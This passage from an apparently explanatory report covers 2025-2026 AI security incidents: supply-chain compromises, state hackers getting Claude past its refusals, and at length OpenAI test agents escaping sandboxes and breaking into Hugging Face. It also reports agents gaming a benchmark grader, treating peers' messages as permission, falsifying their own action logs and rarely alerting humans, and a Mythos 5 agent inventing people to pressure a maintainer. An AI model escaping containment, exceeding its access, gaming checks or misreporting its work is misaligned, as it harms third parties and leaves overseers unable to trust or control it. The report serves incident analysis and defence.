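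Customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake. AWS's controls had let the code through to users. The attack threatened integrity and availability rather than secrecy, as theft would have, and could have harmed customers within minutes of release if the code had worked.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers and automated systems download software. The added code searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

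The attackers got in through another supplier. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying which version to run, so it ran a compromised one. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the scanner shared an environment with the company's permanent publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials.

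First-hand reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. The company FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over a 46-minute period, as Willison noted at the time. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following week, gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute in FutureSearch's figures and about 780 in PyPI's, so the longer period explains most of the gap between the totals. PyPI's figures are the better guide because PyPI runs the registry and wrote later.

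The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download a package many times a day. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM gives the number of organisations that lost credentials. Some people may also have installed LiteLLM unknowingly as part of another product. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88 percent of them had no version limit that would have kept out the malicious release.

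Luck also helped expose this malware, because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until it crashed a developer's computer. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told followers that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

LiteLLM then separated the parts of its build system and began signing releases so that users could check where they came from. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 the new system built, signed and published another malicious version. Checking the signature would not have revealed the problem, because a signature proves only who published a release, and LiteLLM had published this one. The company's ready-made container images, which had been safe in March, were also affected, but its private enterprise release was not.

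### Is this ordinary supply-chain crime?

Criminals were attacking companies through their suppliers long before they had AI products to exploit. Attackers used Gainsight's tokens to get into customers' systems in the same way as Drift's, although Gainsight is not an AI chat tool. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign that hit LiteLLM on 24 March began with the Trivy scanner on 19 March and reached Telnyx, a package for communications software, on 27 March. On this view, the victims' use of AI products explains little about how the attackers succeeded.

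The objection is largely right about the methods. Better training against prompt injection would not have protected Drift's tokens or LiteLLM's publishing credentials, so the failure rates that OpenAI and Anthropic measure don't cover this kind of risk. The most useful defences are also familiar: narrower permissions, short-lived credentials, and a delay of a few days before installing new versions.

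But the objection does not show that wider use of AI leaves the risk unchanged. The Drift breach directly supports part of the argument about shared systems, since one component exposed hundreds of companies together. That component was a sales tool, so counting how many companies depend on the same frontier model would have missed it.

AI products also tend to need broader permissions. A contact form only has to send a visitor's details, but an assistant becomes more useful as it reads more customer records, email and files. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, yet Drift's credentials could also read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Each additional connection gives a thief more to take, though AI products differ from other software only in degree, as Gainsight's access shows.

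Adoption can also be very fast. LiteLLM had 564,712 downloads a month when it was 11 months old, according to Ecosyste.ms' *litellm*. By March 2026 PyPI was recording 15 to 20 million installations a week, more than 100 times the earlier rate. Automated systems account for much of this increase, so the number of organisations using LiteLLM has probably grown by less. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations automatically took the newest version, which left its staff little time to catch a malicious release.

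Salesloft, which has since merged with Clari, is moving towards more capable AI. On 6 March 2026 it named another company's products as Drift's successor, according to their maker, 1mind (2026). These "AI digital teammates" join video calls and guide buyers through a purchase. Salesloft also said customers had deployed its own AI agents more than 369,000 times. Salesloft reduced privileges and improved its logging after the breach, so the newer products are not necessarily less secure, but their work gives companies reason to grant them more access than a website chat box.

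The most distinctive change is that an AI agent can act on what it reads. An attacker could state a goal in ordinary language and leave the agent to find the files and use the victim's cloud permissions. The Amazon Q attacker didn't need this ability to do the intended harm, since a malicious extension can delete files without any AI. An attack through an agent may not need a tampered release either. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that malicious files could lead Amazon Q to run some commands without the user's confirmation. The evidence of harm is much weaker for this route than for stolen credentials, because the attacker's code in Amazon Q never ran, while the Drift thieves took large amounts of data from databases using tokens that customers had granted to a chatbot.

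## Attackers using a public model: the Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, a month after the Drift thefts, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims. So few intrusions would probably not count as a major security incident under the working definition, although some of the victims were important.

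### What the model did and what people did

The hackers chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to spies. They mostly ran security-testing tools that anyone can download for free. A person had to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

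Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. The estimate covers running the attacks but not preparing for them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

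Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers got it to cooperate until their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting malicious use.

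### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, or how often people had to step in.

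Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit established companies. Both Anthropic and Meta had a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and LeCun's remark does not address whether the break-ins happened.

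Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies and research labs it has sharing agreements with. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but it does not let anybody else check the claims. SC Media listed the evidence that would normally support such a disclosure, including victim statements, government confirmation and independent analysis.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese spies would use an American model when its maker could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group partly because its infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese operations, and because the attackers worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Working hours are easy to fake, and Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence.

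Beaumont and Anthropic agree that the techniques were ordinary but disagree about how much that matters. Ordinary techniques are easier for defenders to detect, but a campaign that needs only free tools, a public model and a framework is also easier for other groups to copy. Events in 2026 support Anthropic on this point.

### Confirmed cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the 2025 report because it includes indicators of compromise for several cases. Microsoft had also published an account of one of the methods in July.

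| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 | Email taken from at least 8 organisations, among other thefts |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| French-speaking activist working alone | 42 | At least 14 |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Not given | About 200 customers of one software supplier and thousands of customers of another |

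The last row meets the working definition of a major security incident. Both thefts went through a supplier, as the Drift thefts did. In a related theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI made the thefts faster and reduced how much the thieves had to understand about each victim's systems, though the Drift breach suggests that such thefts are possible without it.

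The Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, concentrated on Ukraine's government and makers of military drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, and automated rewriting makes this much less effective.

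Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it can see only what people do with Claude. The table therefore gives no idea of how common such attacks are. Other companies have found further cases:

- In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Criminals planned to use this one on a large scale against a popular administration tool, but Google found it and alerted the maker, possibly before anyone used it. Google inferred AI's involvement from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score.
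- In August, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- In November, Google reported what it believes is the first attack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that the stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, but gives no number of victims. People had set this system up to attack, whereas nobody ordered the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July.

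The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, mainly concern scams and covert influence campaigns rather than espionage like the Claude Code campaign. OpenAI also found that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, in which case no provider sees the whole operation.

### Many attackers gain skill at once

A state agency used to need years to recruit and train a team of skilled hackers. The activist in the table, working alone, started with publicly available software for running AI attack agents and broke into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also questions the assumption that technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is.

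Attackers can rely on the same public model, just as victims can. When a better version comes out, all the attackers who use it become more capable that day, whereas hackers who learn from experience improve at different times. Within a few weeks, defenders may face many attackers who are more capable than before, with little time to adjust.

Cheaper attacks also put more organisations at risk. Suppose a break-in costs $10,000 in skilled labour and has a 10 percent chance of earning $50,000. The expected income is $5,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the victim's defences and data haven't changed. Small companies and local governments that were never worth a skilled hacker's time could become targets.

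More attempts do not always mean more successful attacks. After the makers of PHP, a programming language many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google thinks AI wrote many of them, and most did not work.

### The time between a flaw and its exploitation

When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Google puts the average time between a fix and the first exploitation at 63 days for 2018, minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation began before the fix was available.

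Prompt updates can still protect people when the average is minus 7 days. For example, if attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before a fix and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be minus 7, but prompt updates would protect people from the second half. Nearly all of the fall in the average since 2018 had happened by 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work. Kutscher (2026) writes in Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, that the company does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

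Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Rapid7 sells security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, but Google's count also rose.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The monthly figure had been 11 earlier that year and had averaged eight in 2025. August may have been exceptional, and investigators who use AI may also be noticing more attacks. But AI is now a more plausible cause of the increase, because the system Google described in November waits for a fix to be released, infers the flaw from it, then writes and uses an exploit without a person's help.

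Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested this ability. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, each costing roughly $1,000 and needing only one click by the victim. Almost any criminal could afford that, but this was a laboratory test and did not measure how quickly criminals act.

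The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have jointly warned that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, argues that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities away from malicious users.

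### Defenders use the same models

Firefox also provides the best evidence for the defenders' side. Its developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser's code and fixed 22 security flaws in one release. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they fixed 271 in another release using an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against an updated browser. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders can search their own systems before attackers do.

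Finding software flaws creates more work for developers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox's developers ran many searches in parallel, each on a particular file, and then had to remove duplicates and track every flaw until someone fixed it. Mozilla has staff for this, but many free software projects depend on a few volunteers, who could receive more reports than they can handle.

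Attackers can also use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, as Epoch AI's experiment demonstrated on the same browser. A large batch of fixes therefore makes users who update safer but puts those who delay at greater risk. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital may wait months to update a scanner because it has to test the change first. Installing fixes in a hurry is also risky, because a faulty update can cause an outage.

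### What a provider can stop

Anthropic can ban the attackers it catches. It says it found no malicious activity of this kind on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards.

Bans often come too late for the first victims. Anthropic needed ten days to establish the full extent of the 2025 campaign, while one of the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers also disguise their activity as that of other customers. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, secret codes that let software use a provider's models at the owner's expense. To Anthropic, the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

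Providers have no such control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but it cannot withdraw them once they are released. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

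On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even with a ten-month gap, open-weight models would by July 2026 have matched anything the Chinese group could use in September 2025. A group repeating that campaign today probably wouldn't need an account with Anthropic, though it would still need a framework and its own computing power.

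The output of closed models may be helping to narrow the gap. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of systematically training their models on the output of American ones, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic makes the same accusation against seven Chinese labs, including Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). It says the largest operation, by people affiliated with Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

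The gap still gives defenders a head start if they get the strongest models first, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. They have roughly half a year to find and fix the flaws such a model can detect before attackers can download an equally capable one. Users benefit only if they install the fixes within the same period.

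## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a break-in nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had only given the agents a series of exercises to do on its own computers. Nobody told them to enter another company's systems, whereas the spies and criminals that Anthropic and Google caught had set their agents to attack somebody.

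Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### The test and its impossible tasks

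The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI uses the test to learn how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs, so it switched off the usual safety filters. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

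Some of the tasks have no legitimate solution, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control over the program. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

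Agents also had much longer to work than OpenAI's products allow, and those with the largest reasoning budgets were the most likely to join in.

### The sequence of events

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They all used one internal service to install software, and some found they could leave messages for each other there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

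| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up a message board and reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 | Agents extract secrets from a Hugging Face server in the early morning and run their own commands on one by the afternoon |
| 12 | Many agents stop at about 01:30, while others gain administrator access to more systems |
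| 13 | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents first spent two days preparing on an outside computer they had taken over, then began breaking into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

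The agents divided up the work. One that was running out of time passed its notes to another with a much larger budget, which then assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so the rest could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time.

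### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test, though they also read some technical records of customers' search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or published software.

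The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in someone's account at another service. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own research computers and had administrator access to one cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

Few organisations were affected and the confirmed losses were small, so the break-in falls short of a major security incident under the working definition. It was a near miss, because many other organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, and criminals with the same access would have had good reason to tamper with those downloads. The agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the proposal was closed without being adopted. They were looking for information about a test, and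 that aim probably protected Hugging Face's users as much as any security measure did.

### How each company noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other, and late that month an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the agents' message board, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

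On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so OpenAI rebuilt it. The rebuild also erased the message board, but the people leading the response did not realise what the board meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

The sandboxes failed to isolate the agents because they depended on a shared service that the agents could misuse. Monitoring failed partly because OpenAI was not running its automated monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. People had also seen important signs weeks earlier, but the warnings did not reach anyone who understood them and could stop the work.

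Hugging Face did better. Its automated detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off access about two and a half days after the first secrets leaked. By then the attack had shrunk. All the main coordinating agents had stopped by early on 12 July, most at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but don't know what it was, and nobody appears to have stopped them in response to the attack.

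OpenAI staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Over the next day they blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later withdrew the main model involved from research use.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the break-in mainly as a search for answers. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in finding out how the test was scored.

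Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They began looking for ways to fool this check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the flags they already had.

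The evidence on motive comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Learning about the scoring or getting access to it came up in the reasoning of 97 agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts came up in 89. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Because most agents mentioned both, the companies and the outside investigators disagree less than it first seems. An AI model classified the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

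None of the accounts suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote that its task was impossible, noted "peers doing it", and carried on. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. A few refused, and one blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have been social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

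Agents also accepted each other's messages as permission, which is much like prompt injection except that no attacker was involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, agents had also earned high scores by exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which made such behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent during one training run.

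### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of the text themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were analysing. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

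The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because in about 7 percent of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler falsifications.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own computers, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment, but they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

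The sequence of events is on firmer ground than the motives, because Hugging Face reconstructed much of it separately from its own records.

### Whether the incident says anything about released models

The main reason to doubt the incident's relevance is that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They also lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into outside systems while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model has the standing instructions and surrounding software of a real product.

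That result is preliminary. OpenAI credits it to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another, and does not publish the rate before or after the change. The word "can" also suggests a good result rather than a typical one. The figure applies to OpenAI's own products, but companies that build applications through the API write their own instructions.

A 100-fold fall would still matter a great deal, because it would have reduced 700 attackers to about seven, which might never have found each other. But customers run far more agents than OpenAI did in this test. If one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside system when its task proved impossible, and a product's safeguards cut this to one in 100,000, a million impossible tasks would still lead to ten attacks. Both rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

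The other 35 or so of the 700 agents, about 5 percent, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. One of them repeated an attack that the research model's agents had discovered and ran code on a Hugging Face server. It tried to go further, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it. Another Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. This is good evidence that a released model without its safeguards can join a break-in, but much weaker evidence that Sol would have started one, because its agents were mostly using other agents' discoveries.

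The first known attempt to break through the shared service came on 8 May, during training on a spreadsheet task. The agent needed linked files that it could not open, and tried to force a way to the internet. Four days later, an agent that was missing a scientific data file left the first note asking others for help. Missing files and broken links are common in offices, so these cases may be more relevant to office work than a hacking test is, though these agents too were in training and had no product safeguards.

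OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In early experiments, the system that reviews risky actions in Codex would have caught most of the dangerous steps. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

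Newer training may also help, since GPT-6 Astra never followed the improper instructions on OpenAI's simulated message board. But OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones that no provider can supervise, will soon have abilities like those of the agents in this incident.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

In the following weeks, other developers searched their records or disclosed their own incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident at the end of July.

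| Incident | Models involved | Confirmed effects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Access to production systems, five customer datasets and four code repositories |
| OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent | A breach whose direct effects Australia's prime minister called minor |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |
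| Meta | A Meta model | Entry to another company's systems |
| Google | Gemini | Entry to three companies' systems |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No real-world harm found |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, about three months after it happened, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" even though its direct effects were minor.

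The news about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check past tests, and it found its first three incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* names the models and says the incidents went back to April. The fourth dates from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude had some reason to think its targets were fictional, though Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were real. OpenAI's agents had less excuse, since many of them wrote that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task.

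CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report the Meta and Google cases, which both developers confirmed.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The samples are small, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

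In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI acknowledges that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, narrowly prevented some of the attempts from succeeding.

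Some of AISI's tasks wrongly appeared impossible to the agents, much like those in ExploitGym. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so removing impossible tasks would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent, compared with 8 percent at AISI. The two rates are little help in judging which tests were riskier for an agent with internet access, because all of AISI's agents had access and Anthropic's were not supposed to. A later search of millions more transcripts found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents.

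Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are all models that Anthropic or OpenAI has released, but they ran without some or all of their usual safeguards in the tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. These cases show what released models can do, but not how often the versions that customers use would do it.

### What the operators learned

Detection was slow in nearly every case. AISI's agents misbehaved for about three days before an alert on 28 July, though staff then stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI began the final shutdown 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for months. Testers had expected their closed environments to contain the agents, so they had less reason to watch what happened inside.

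OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. The break-in happened largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face now has serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

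Victims also had trouble working out who was responsible. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. It suspected either a commercial model with disabled safeguards or an open-weight one, and reported the attack to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

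The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents three days later, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its own investigation. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because criminals often attack through other companies' computers, so Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal if OpenAI had not searched its own systems.

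It is also hard to settle who is responsible once the source is known. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. Schneier on Security compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. A prosecutor would have to address the fact that nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. However, California has since sued the company.

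A victim who is notified late has less time to replace stolen credentials and check for tampering. OpenAI's delay probably did Hugging Face little harm, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. An organisation that had not noticed an intrusion, as seems possible in some of the other cases, would have depended entirely on the developer to tell it.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant giving them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours rather than days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own systems before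 an attack, though it does not oppose such safeguards.

Wijk and colleagues ran into the same problem when they began analysing the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI turned off the filters for them, which they describe as crucial to their work. Providers could vet security teams in advance and give them the same access, but arranging it during an attack would delay the victim's response.

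## The CrowdStrike outage and dependence on a few AI models

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, air travel was in disarray and hospitals cancelled appointments. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

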